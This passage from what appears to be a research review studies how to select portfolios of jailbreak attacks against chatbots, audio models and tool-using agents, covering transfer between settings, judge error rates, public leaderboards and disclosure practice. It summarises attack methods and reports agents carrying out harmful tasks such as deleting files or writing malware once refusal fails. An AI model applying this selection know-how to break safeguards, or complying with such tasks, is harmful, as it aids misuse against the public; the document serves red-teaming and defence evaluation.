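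Records of other models can make this exploration more informative. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected responses from 82 models to about 2,600 jailbreak prompts and harmless ones. They placed the models on a map where models that answer the same prompts similarly are close together. To predict how vulnerable a new model was, they sent it a few prompts, found its neighbours on the map, and combined the neighbours' known success rates with the new model's own results.

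The new model's own result gets more weight as more prompts are tested. Its average weight was 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50. With five or more prompts, the combined estimate worked better than assuming that a model would be about as vulnerable as others from the same developer. With 50 prompts, about 2% of a full test, the estimate was good at spotting the most vulnerable quarter of models.

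Helm and colleagues predicted overall vulnerability, not which attacks would work, and they split the models at random, so many of the test models had relatives in the training data. They also found that a defence tuned on the most similar model worked better than one tuned on a model from the same developer. If attack records follow the same pattern, as they may, a tester should give more weight to results from targets that behave similarly than to results from targets by the same developer. Testing this would require a record of which attacks worked on each model.

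### Generating more varied training problems

Solver researchers have a further remedy for small or unrepresentative records, which is to create new training problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Generalizable Parallel Algorithm Portfolios for Binary Optimization Problems*, describe a cycle with two steps:

1. Keep the training problems fixed and improve the portfolio on them.
2. Keep the portfolio fixed, generate problems on which it does badly, and add them to the training set.

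Repeating the cycle helps the portfolio cover its weak spots. Earlier versions needed an expert to write a problem generator for each type of problem. The newer method, DACE, trains neural networks to imitate the known problems and varies those networks to produce new ones. On three practical tasks, including making compiled programs smaller, it built better portfolios than an earlier method that used hand-written generators.

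Hard problems aren't always useful, because a problem may be hard for every solver. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Parallel Algorithm Portfolios via Potential-Aware Instance Generation with LLMs*, therefore look for problems where the portfolio can improve. They make small random changes to the solvers and keep the generated problems where these changes improve the results most. If the portfolio's best route between a set of cities is 110 km and a slightly altered solver finds one of 100 km, the problem scores 10%.

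Their method, PIAC, started with eight route-finding problems and used a language model to write programs that alter them. The next table shows how much longer the resulting routes were than near-optimal ones on new problems with three layouts of cities. In the last two, the cities spread out from a point or bunch up around one.

| Training problems | Scattered at random | Spread out | Bunched up |
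|---|---|---|---|
| No generated problems (best rival method) | 14.5% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Simple random alterations | 12.7% | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| Alterations by written programs, hardest kept | 12.3% | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Alterations by written programs, most improvable kept | 11.5% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

Even simple random alterations helped on all three layouts. Across all six layouts, the full method reduced the excess length by about a fifth compared with the best competing method.

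Nobody seems to have used this cycle to choose jailbreak attacks. The equivalent of an improvable problem would be a request that some other attack breaks but the current portfolio doesn't. A request that no attack breaks doesn't help choose between attacks. The cycle would also need a reliable judge, or it would fill the training set with requests that the judge scores wrongly.

New requests alone would not prepare a portfolio for a new detector, so the tester should also vary the target. Helm and colleagues show an easy way to do this: they turned a small Gemma model into 100 different targets by giving it different standing instructions. A tester could also add a range of filters, then choose the attacks that together succeed on the most requests across all combinations of instructions and filters. The resulting portfolio might still fail against a filter that works on a different principle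 from any in the mix, which is a reason to keep exploring.

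## Does a portfolio built on chat attacks carry over to images, tools and agents?

Some chat attacks also work well on other kinds of system, but their ranking often changes, and testers can't run every attack on every kind of system. On agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, an attack can also stop the model from refusing but still fail because it garbled the task. Nobody seems to have chosen a portfolio from chat records and tested it on agents.

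### What an attack can alter

In a text chat, an attacker controls only the words. With a model that accepts speech, the attacker can also change how the words are spoken. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports tests that varied pitch, speaking rate, tone and accent. With a model that accepts images, the attacker can change the picture. An agent also reads web pages, files and tool output, any of which may contain an attacker's text.

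Some of the best attacks on agents have no counterpart in chat. *LITMUS* (2026), which tests agents in real operating systems, found that attacks hidden in material the agent reads worked best against both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dressing up the request itself made DeepSeek somewhat more compliant, but Claude reacted quite differently. A portfolio chosen from chat records can't include the hidden attacks, because those records contain no results for them.

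Other attacks can't be used on the new target at all. *Con Instruction* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on models that take images can't be applied to a model that takes audio. When a portfolio loses an attack this way, the tester should rerun greedy selection on the remaining attacks rather than take the next one in the ranking, which may add nothing.

### The same attacks as text and as speech

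*JALMBench* (2025) ran four text attacks on 12 audio models, both in writing and read aloud. The attacks generally succeeded more often when spoken, although two models were much more vulnerable to the written versions. An attack based on persuasion did best in both forms, with success rates above 90% on most models, so a tester who could run only one attack could have picked it from the text results.

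*AudioJailbreak* (2025) found a less encouraging result. Strong text attacks were ineffective when read aloud to models that process sound directly. The two studies may differ because they used different families of attack. Persuasion uses ordinary language and still works when read aloud, whereas the gradient-based search used in *AudioJailbreak* tends to produce unpronounceable strings.

How well an attack carries over also depends on the model. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), moving a story-based attack from text to audio raised its success rate from 44% to 58% on GPT-4o Realtime but lowered it from 99% to 85% on Qwen2.5-Omni.

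### When success means an action

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents and paired each with a chat version. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the chat requests, but a browser agent built on it attempted 74% of the tasks. On such a target, a jailbreak is useful only for the remaining 26%, and the plain request belongs in the portfolio because it takes the least effort to run.

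Jailbreak wording doesn't reliably make attacks more successful once a model has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same requests with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call. Adding pressure or jailbreak-style framing raised the overall rate of unsafe calls from 54% to 68% on one model, left it unchanged at 29% on another, and lowered it from 17% to 15% on a third.

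An agent can also comply with a harmful request but fail to carry it out. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked code agents, which write and run programs, to produce malicious software. Of the requests, 61% got compliance, but only 27% led to a program that ran without errors. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) tried 1,028 winning prompts from an earlier contest on an ordinary document-search assistant. Of these, 81% triggered the forbidden tool, but only 53% did so with valid arguments.

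Judging an attack only by the agent's final reply can also undercount successes. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that a defence could filter the reply successfully while the plan, the memory or the tool use remained unsafe.

### Chat jailbreaks on code agents

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on chat attacks that spoil the task. It describes an attacking agent that tests code agents. The agent first tries the plain request. If that fails, it can use four published chat jailbreaks and a tool that suggests different code with the same effect, then revise the prompt and try again. It also stores its successes and looks up the three most similar ones before each new task.

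The main test had 810 risky tasks, such as deleting a sensitive file. After each attempt, a script checked the sandbox, an isolated environment where the code ran, to see whether the harm had happened. The next table shows the results for one code agent, OpenCodeInterpreter. Its middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Attack | Not refused | Task completed, if not refused | Success rate |
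|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Gradient-based search | 87% | 63% | 55% |
| Trained model, unreadable additions | 67% | 61% | 41% |
| Trained model, readable additions | 85% | 54% | 46% |
| Genetic search | 72% | 40% | 29% |
| Disguised request | 80% | 47% | 38% |
| RedCodeAgent | 92% | 78% | 72% |

None of the five chat jailbreaks beat the plain request. Adding readable text to the request did not increase refusals, but it lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points because the agent's code more often failed to do the harmful task.

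Across two code agents and three sets of tasks, a chat jailbreak beat the plain request in 9 of 30 comparisons and did worse in the other 21. Seven of the nine wins came on two sets of tasks where the agent refused more than 80% of plain requests, so the jailbreaks helped mainly where refusal was the main obstacle.

The methods still complemented one another. The plain request and the first four jailbreaks in the table together covered 68.6% of the tasks. Even genetic search, the weakest of them, added about 15 tasks that the others missed. RedCodeAgent covered 72.5% and averaged 121 seconds per task, compared with 150 seconds for running the five methods in order until one succeeded.

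RedCodeAgent also succeeded on 82 tasks where every other method failed. If those methods were the same five, they must have succeeded on about 51 tasks that RedCodeAgent missed, and running all six methods would have succeeded on about 79% of tasks.

Choosing among tools explains only part of RedCodeAgent's success. With gradient-based search as its only tool, it reached a success rate of 65.7%, about 60% of its gain over the plain request. The rate was 72.5% with five tools and 69.0% with eight. Memory mattered more. With the tasks in random order, removing it cut success from 70.3% to 61.2%, well below the share of tasks the five simple methods covered together.

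Guo and colleagues never repeated the plain request, so their study can't show whether variety helped. They gave each jailbreak up to three rounds, and the best of them, gradient-based search, succeeded in 59.1% of cases. One plain request plus one round of that search succeeded in 62.5%, which favours mixing methods. But the plain request had the highest success rate of any single method and took only 36 seconds, so four plain requests would have fitted into the 150 seconds that the five methods needed.

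Defences can also behave differently on agents. LlamaGuard, the detector that changed the ranking of chat attacks on GPT-5.2, lowered no success rate in the table by more than 4 points. A text-based detector may not classify a request to delete a file as harmful.

### Long conversations with tools

Some chat attacks depend on a conversation of several turns, which tool use can interrupt. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran three such attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to seven turns for each of 200 HarmBench requests. One escalates gradually, one is organised around roles, and one plans the conversation and revises the plan as it goes. A controlling agent runs all three and can erase failed turns from the conversation the target sees. The table compares text-only conversations with ones where the target had tools.

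| Attack | Text only | With tools | Requests gained | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 91% | 78% | 11 | 37 |
| Roles | 51% | 56% | 42 | 32 |
| Planning and revising | 76% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Planning did far better than roles in the text tests, but the two were level with tools. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls break up the story that escalation and planning depend on, while roles set up at the start can survive the interruption. Gradual escalation used different judging instructions, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

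The losses for escalation and planning are too lopsided to be luck. The gain for roles could be luck, since a split at least as uneven as 42 to 32 happens by chance about 30% of the time. The gains and losses on individual requests are also partly noise, since running the escalation attack in different software, with no tools in either case, changed the outcome on 37 requests, compared with 48 when the target got tools. Dou and Yang don't report how many requests the three attacks broke together, so it isn't clear whether tools made them more or less complementary.

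### From chat results to agent results

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the same kind of attack on a bare model and inside an agent system. They used a second model to refine prompts against GPT-OSS-20B and succeeded on 15 of 38 requests. They then inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the workflow of a sales-analysis system built on the same model. Sent as user messages, the prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between points.

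Wicaksono and colleagues also took 15 requests that the bare model had withstood and ran attacks for them inside the system. Average success was 37% at points without tool calls and 46% at points with them. They call these agent-only vulnerabilities, but the bare model had faced only one search per request, which succeeded 39% of the time. If all the requests were equally hard, a second search on the bare model would have succeeded on about 39% of these requests too. The 57% has a similar problem, because nobody sent the winning prompts to the bare model again. Prompts that had worked inside the system lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness when resent at the same point.

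Attacks can rank differently depending on what counts as success. When Mia and colleagues ran nine chat attacks on an agent and judged its final reply, genetic search did best, with a 76% success rate. In the RedCodeAgent table, which counted an attack as successful only if the harm happened, genetic search did worst. The two studies also used different models and requests, which may explain part of the reversal.

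Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing a chat portfolio on agents. They tried the plain request, three fixed additions taken from chat jailbreaks, and rewriting by people. Rewriting did best on all eight agents, and all five attacks together covered 1 to 9 points more than the combination of rewriting and the plain request. The best fixed addition was a prefix describing the setting as a sandbox on the GPT-4o agent, but a suffix found by random search on the Llama 3.1 agent. Kumar and colleagues didn't choose these attacks from chat records, and they ran only plain requests on the chat versions, so their results can't show whether a ranking of attacks on chat carries over to agents.

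### The experiment that would answer the question

The experiment needs harmful goals written in two forms, as a chat request and as an agent task with a script that checks whether the harm happened. The 100 pairs from Kumar and colleagues are a start, but 400 would be better, with 200 for choosing attacks and 200 for testing them. The same models should serve as chatbots and as agents, so that only the kind of system changes. It would then run as follows:

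1. Run 20 attacks five times each on the 200 training goals in chat, and build a chat portfolio by greedy selection.
2. Run the same attacks on the same goals as agent tasks, and build an agent portfolio in the same way.
3. Run both portfolios on the 200 test goals as agent tasks, with the same budget in minutes or dollars.
4. As a control, spend that budget on repeated runs of the single attack that did best in the agent training runs. The plain request should be one of the candidates.

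The share of the gain that carries over is then

(chat portfolio − control) / (agent portfolio − control),

where each term is the coverage on the test goals. If the control covers 60%, the agent portfolio 80% and the chat portfolio 75%, three quarters of the gain has carried over. A negative share, when the agent portfolio beats the control, would mean that the tester should have ignored the chat portfolio and repeated one good attack. The chat portfolio should also face the test goals in chat, because if it doesn't beat repetition there, it has no gain to carry over.

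With 200 test goals, the comparison could detect fairly small differences. For example, a lead of 22 goals to 8 over the control would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

The experiment should use at least two agent frameworks, because *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) found that attack success depends on both the model and the software around it. The tester also has to restore files, memory and conversation before every attempt. Otherwise a failed attack could affect the next one, and the attacks in the portfolio would no longer be independent.

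The agent runs would take up most of the machine time. Step 2 needs 20,000 runs for each agent, or about 670 hours at two minutes each, though many machines can share the work. Defences can make the runs much slower. In tests by Mia and colleagues, one agent took 72 seconds to respond without a defence and 825 seconds with SmoothLLM.

Another portfolio could draw on attacks that exist only for agents, such as text hidden in files. Comparing it with the agent portfolio would show how much coverage a tester loses by using only attacks designed for chat.

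## What does a portfolio's result say about a model's safety?

If a portfolio breaks 80% of requests, someone with the same attacks and budget could get harmful help with about 80% of similar requests, provided the judge was right. Judge errors matter more for a portfolio than for a single attack, because one failed attack wrongly judged successful is enough to count a request as broken. A low score shows that these attacks failed on most requests, but an attacker who designs a new one for this defence may still succeed.

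### How judging errors add up

A judge's rare mistakes add up across the attacks in a portfolio, as they did over repeated attempts in the third section. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as successful jailbreaks, independently each time, then 30 attacks that all fail on a request have a 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, chance of producing at least one false success.

A portfolio that actually succeeds on 40% of requests would then record false successes on 45% of the remaining 60%, which brings its measured coverage to 67%. A single attack that actually succeeds on 30% with one attempt would measure about 31%. The portfolio's measured lead would be 36 points, when its actual lead is 10.

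The same errors make a real lead look smaller when the best attack also gets 30 attempts per request, because the judge then has just as many chances to count one of its harmless responses as a successful jailbreak. A portfolio that really covers 50% of requests would score 73%, and repeated runs of the best attack that really cover 40% would score 67%, so the lead shrinks by almost half.

These figures hold only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge made the same mistake about a request every time, false successes would stay at 2%. Different attacks probably draw more varied responses than repeated runs of one attack, so a portfolio may produce more false successes than repetition does.

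Timm and colleagues measured the errors of the judge they used for the FAR.AI leaderboard. The judge passes a response only if it complies, addresses the request and contains enough of the harmful information on a prepared list. Compared with human verdicts on 600 responses, the judge wrongly passed 2.3% of failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real ones. On chemical weapons requests, it wrongly passed 7.6% of failed jailbreaks. At that rate, 30 independent attempts would produce at least one false success on 91% of the requests that no attempt really broke. False successes mostly don't affect the leaderboard itself, because a few scattered ones can't make a jailbreak look universal.

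Missed jailbreaks lower a portfolio's score mostly on requests that only one attack breaks. If the judge has a 23.6% chance of missing each successful attack, and its errors are independent, it misses all three attacks that break the same request only about 1% of the time. When only one attack succeeds, the chance of missing the jailbreak is the full 23.6%. The judge therefore tends to overlook the successes that make an unusual attack worth including.

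### Rechecking the successes

The simplest remedy is to have a second judge check every response that the first judge counts as a success. If each judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless responses as successes, and their mistakes are independent, 30 attacks produce a false success that both judges accept on only 1.2% of the requests that no attack actually broke. But two language models may well make the same mistakes. If the second judge accepts 30% of the first judge's false successes, the figure rises to 17%.

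A second judge also rejects some real jailbreaks, so people should make the final decision where possible. When the security company Gray Swan ran an agent red-teaming contest with AISI, the institute helped calibrate the automated judging and handled all appeals by hand.

Human labellers also make mistakes. Timm and colleagues found 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. Reviewers relabelled them without seeing either verdict and agreed with the judge on 18. Hiding the verdicts matters because a reviewer who knows that a response has already passed may read it less critically.

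If the tester stopped attacking each request after the first success and a reviewer rejects that success, the tester has to go back and run the remaining attacks, because one of them might still succeed.

The other remedy is to correct the score. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single attempt:

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly passes. Solving for α gives

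α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

With the FAR.AI judge's overall error rates, a measured attack success rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 24%, because the judge misses more successes than it falsely reports.

For a portfolio, t and f have to describe the verdict on the whole set of responses to a request, and small errors in them can change the corrected coverage a lot. The portfolio that scored 67% had a true coverage of 40%, with a judge that wrongly counted 2% of harmless responses as successful attacks. Assuming the judge catches every request that is really broken, a tester who put that rate at 1.5% would calculate a corrected coverage of 48%, and one who put it at 2.5% would calculate 30%.

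Checking a random sample of the successes by hand is more reliable. If people read every response scored as a success for 100 of the requests that the portfolio seemed to break, they might find that 59 of those requests were really broken. With an apparent coverage of 67%, true coverage would then be about 67% × 59%, or 40%, give or take 6 or 7 points. To estimate how many jailbreaks were missed, they also need to read some responses to the requests that the portfolio seemed not to break.

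### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare jailbreak testing to a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that wouldn't show the new drug was better, even if both numbers were accurate. They therefore argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures those quantities accurately.

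To meet the first condition, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, what the attacker knows, what budget the attacker has, and how several attempts combine into one result. Comparing a portfolio's coverage with a one-shot score is like comparing the two survival rates. The control avoids this by repeating the best attack on the same total budget.

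Very different tests can share the same name. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page uses results from a leaderboard that sends each request directly and grades the responses with its own classifier. The original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and grades the responses with a different classifier, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Even the ranking of models can depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that leading closed models rank differently under single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Their employer, Cisco, reported success rates across 15 models of 2% to 65% for single-turn attacks and 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but that interest is a weaker explanation for a change in ranking.

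The second condition can fail even when everyone uses the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one model scores 46% and the other 60%. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

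A judge's error rate can also differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that unreadable additions to a prompt may make a model produce confused answers, which judges tend to mistake for harmful ones. These mistakes are a particular danger when choosing a portfolio. Suppose the first few members leave 40 requests unbroken. Attack X breaks three of them. Attack Y breaks none, but the judge wrongly marks 15% of its garbled responses as harmful, so it appears to break six, and greedy selection picks it over X. Testers should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each attack, and recheck the attack record before choosing from it.

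### What it means when nothing works

A portfolio's coverage is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because a real jailbreak proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is safe. The bound applies only to the budget and the kinds of request tested.

If a portfolio fails on all of n randomly chosen requests, its true success rate on requests of that kind, including untested ones, is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 400 requests, the bound is about 0.75%. This bound, known as the rule of three, assumes that the judge misses no successful attacks, and it doesn't cover attacks outside the portfolio.

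Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI applied the same rule to attacks. They drew 1,000 random combinations from a pool of 67 techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unlikely that more than about 0.3% of combinations work. But the pool allows over 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

An attacker who knows what to look for chooses combinations deliberately rather than at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 combinations from the same pool. The table shows how many in each set were universal jailbreaks in at least one field of misuse.

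| Model | 1,000 random combinations | 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's failure against the two stronger models is better evidence of their robustness than the random search's result. But neither set includes attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

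The judge also missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, so some successes may not have been counted. If it missed a third for every attack, one that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, and a tester should reread the near misses in biology before treating that result as reassuring. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but say that this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

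Fixed tests have a poor record of predicting what a determined attacker will achieve. Researchers repeatedly published defences for image classifiers that stopped the standard attacks, and others then broke them with attacks designed for those defences. Some of the defences hid the gradient, the signal many attacks use to choose how to change an image, but did not make the classifier's mistakes any rarer. An attacker who realised this could estimate the gradient another way.

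Something similar has happened with language models. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested defences against which automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates below 10%. People attacking over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests. Because the people had more turns, this isn't a fair comparison of human and automated attackers, but it does show that the low rates did not mean the defences were secure.

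Passing an old test also becomes less informative as developers learn to block the attacks in it. Davies argues in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considers it "extremely likely" that evaluations overlook important threats. The paper discusses tests for dangerous capabilities, and it says a clean result is easier to justify if the evaluators have advantages that real attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. In a jailbreak test, the developer could give the red team a similar advantage by showing it how the filters score each attempt. If a portfolio and a well-informed red team both fail to jailbreak the model, that is much stronger evidence of safety than either failure alone.

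### What the public rankings measure

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model breaks within one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on requests about biological weapons, while Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and it collects new attacks through public contests.

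A one-attempt success rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. If every attempt on every request had the same 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would break 51% of requests. But if 1.4% of requests always broke and the rest never did, 50 attempts would still break only 1.4%. The contests give some idea of what persistent attackers can achieve. In the one that ended on November 27, 2026, 0.3% of attempts on the hardest model to break succeeded, or about one in 330. At that rate a single user would rarely succeed, but a crowd sending thousands of messages could expect to succeed several times.

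FAR.AI's dollar figures describe an attacker who searches through many attacks. The estimate is roughly

price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

The hypothetical attacker tries each attack on eight requests in a field, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and otherwise tries it on about 100 more. The formula also raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate weaknesses. This is the most informative of the three public measures for anyone interested in portfolios, because it accounts for how varied the successful attacks are.

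The dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the quick first check, the median cost across the five fields rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Grok 4.5 still has the lower median. Where the search found nothing, the figure is a statistical lower bound that mainly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. Biology on Grok 4.5 has the same lower bound of $14,200 as every field on Claude Fable 5.

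The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a different purpose. It combines five evaluations and rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026). If it rewarded only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. One of the five evaluations, FORTRESS, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart, according to its maker, Scale AI.

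This balance is useful to a company choosing a model, but it makes the index a poor guide to how well a model resists many attacks. The index covers only common adversarial techniques and combines those results with results for ordinary requests. It also tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, but tests closed models through their developers' services, which may include classifiers. This difference is realistic, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifier out, but it means a closed model's score describes the whole service and not just the model.

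None of the three headline numbers is union coverage. Imagine three models, each tested with one attempt from each of 20 attacks.

| Model | Average attack | Best attack | All 20 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack breaks a different 4% of requests | 4% | 4% | 80% |
| Every attack breaks the same 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| One attack breaks 80%, the rest break nothing | 4% | 80% | 80% |

An average one-attempt rate doesn't distinguish these models. A search for universal jailbreaks would identify only the third. The first would look as strong as the second in that search, even though it is as exposed as the third to someone with all 20 attacks. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* lets readers view results by model, attack or defence, which helps them find a single dangerous attack. But distinguishing the first model from the second requires results for each request, not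 just success rates for each attack.

Union coverage treats every success as equally serious. Timm and colleagues checked whether responses were specific and relevant, but not whether the information was correct. In a post on its safeguards for Fable 5, Anthropic noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a framework that grades a jailbreak on how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the scoring system for software flaws. Grading a portfolio's successes this way would show whether its last few members add dangerous jailbreaks or trivial ones.

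### What a portfolio report should contain

MLCommons (2026) argues that ad hoc testing makes jailbreak results hard to defend. For a portfolio, a reader needs at least the following to judge the result:

- The members, with their versions and settings, and how the tester chose them. The requests used for choosing should be separate from those used for the final score.
- The target, including its defences and the dates of the test.
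- The full cost, with queries to the target, tokens used by attacking models and the cost of judging listed separately.
- Coverage at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts per request. Two portfolios that both reach 80% are very different if one gets there in ten attempts and the other in a thousand.
- What each member added when it joined, and how many requests only that member broke. If two attacks are near-copies, neither breaks anything alone, but removing both could lose a lot of coverage.
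- The result of spending the same total budget on the best single attack, and the result for plain requests under the same judge. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* makes the same demand for its own benchmark, which uses identical criteria with and without an attack.
- The judge's error rates for each attack and each target, and how many successes survived a recheck.
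- A margin of error for the difference between the portfolio and the single attack, calculated by resampling whole requests. Thirty attempts on one request are not thirty independent pieces of evidence about other requests.

The most useful addition would be the attack record, with the requests and attacks identified only by codes. Other researchers could then calculate overlaps, try other portfolios and find errors. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't repair a flawed comparison because nobody had logged the results in enough detail.

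### Does better selection help attackers?

Anything that helps a red team break more requests with fewer attempts could also help a criminal do so. Attackers have a reason to limit their attempts, since a developer may close an account that keeps sending suspicious prompts. Someone with one harmful goal also needs only one success rather than high coverage, and a short list of varied attacks is a good way to get it.

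FAR.AI publishes the results but withholds the attacks. Timm and colleagues removed operational details, and gave the developers a full version before publication so that they could make improvements. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request that version. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also argues that little of this was secret, because some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes, and there are known defences for every weakness FAR.AI found.

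By contrast, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* released all 537 of its successful conversations and a collection of tactics to support research on stronger defences. Open release lets everyone check the work and train models against the attacks, but it also gives the attacks to people who would use them, including against open-weight models that nobody can patch.

Private disclosure works only if researchers have someone to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, but a portfolio may work on models from several developers, and researchers would need to notify each one.

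Publishing the selection method would help attackers little, because greedy selection is decades old and an attacker could already try popular jailbreaks one after another. A recent attack record for a model in public use is far more sensitive, because it shows which attacks to try first. Testers can publish the attacks' coverage, resource use and overlaps under coded names right away, and withhold the real names until developers have had time to respond. Outsiders can't repeat the test until the names are released, so someone independent should have access to the full record in the meantime.

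Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, used to be pessimistic about defending models against people who want to cause mass harm. By July 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had made him relatively optimistic that careful deployment could contain the worst misuse. If defences can work that well, developers have more to gain from learning which attacks still get through, which strengthens the case for sharing full records with them.
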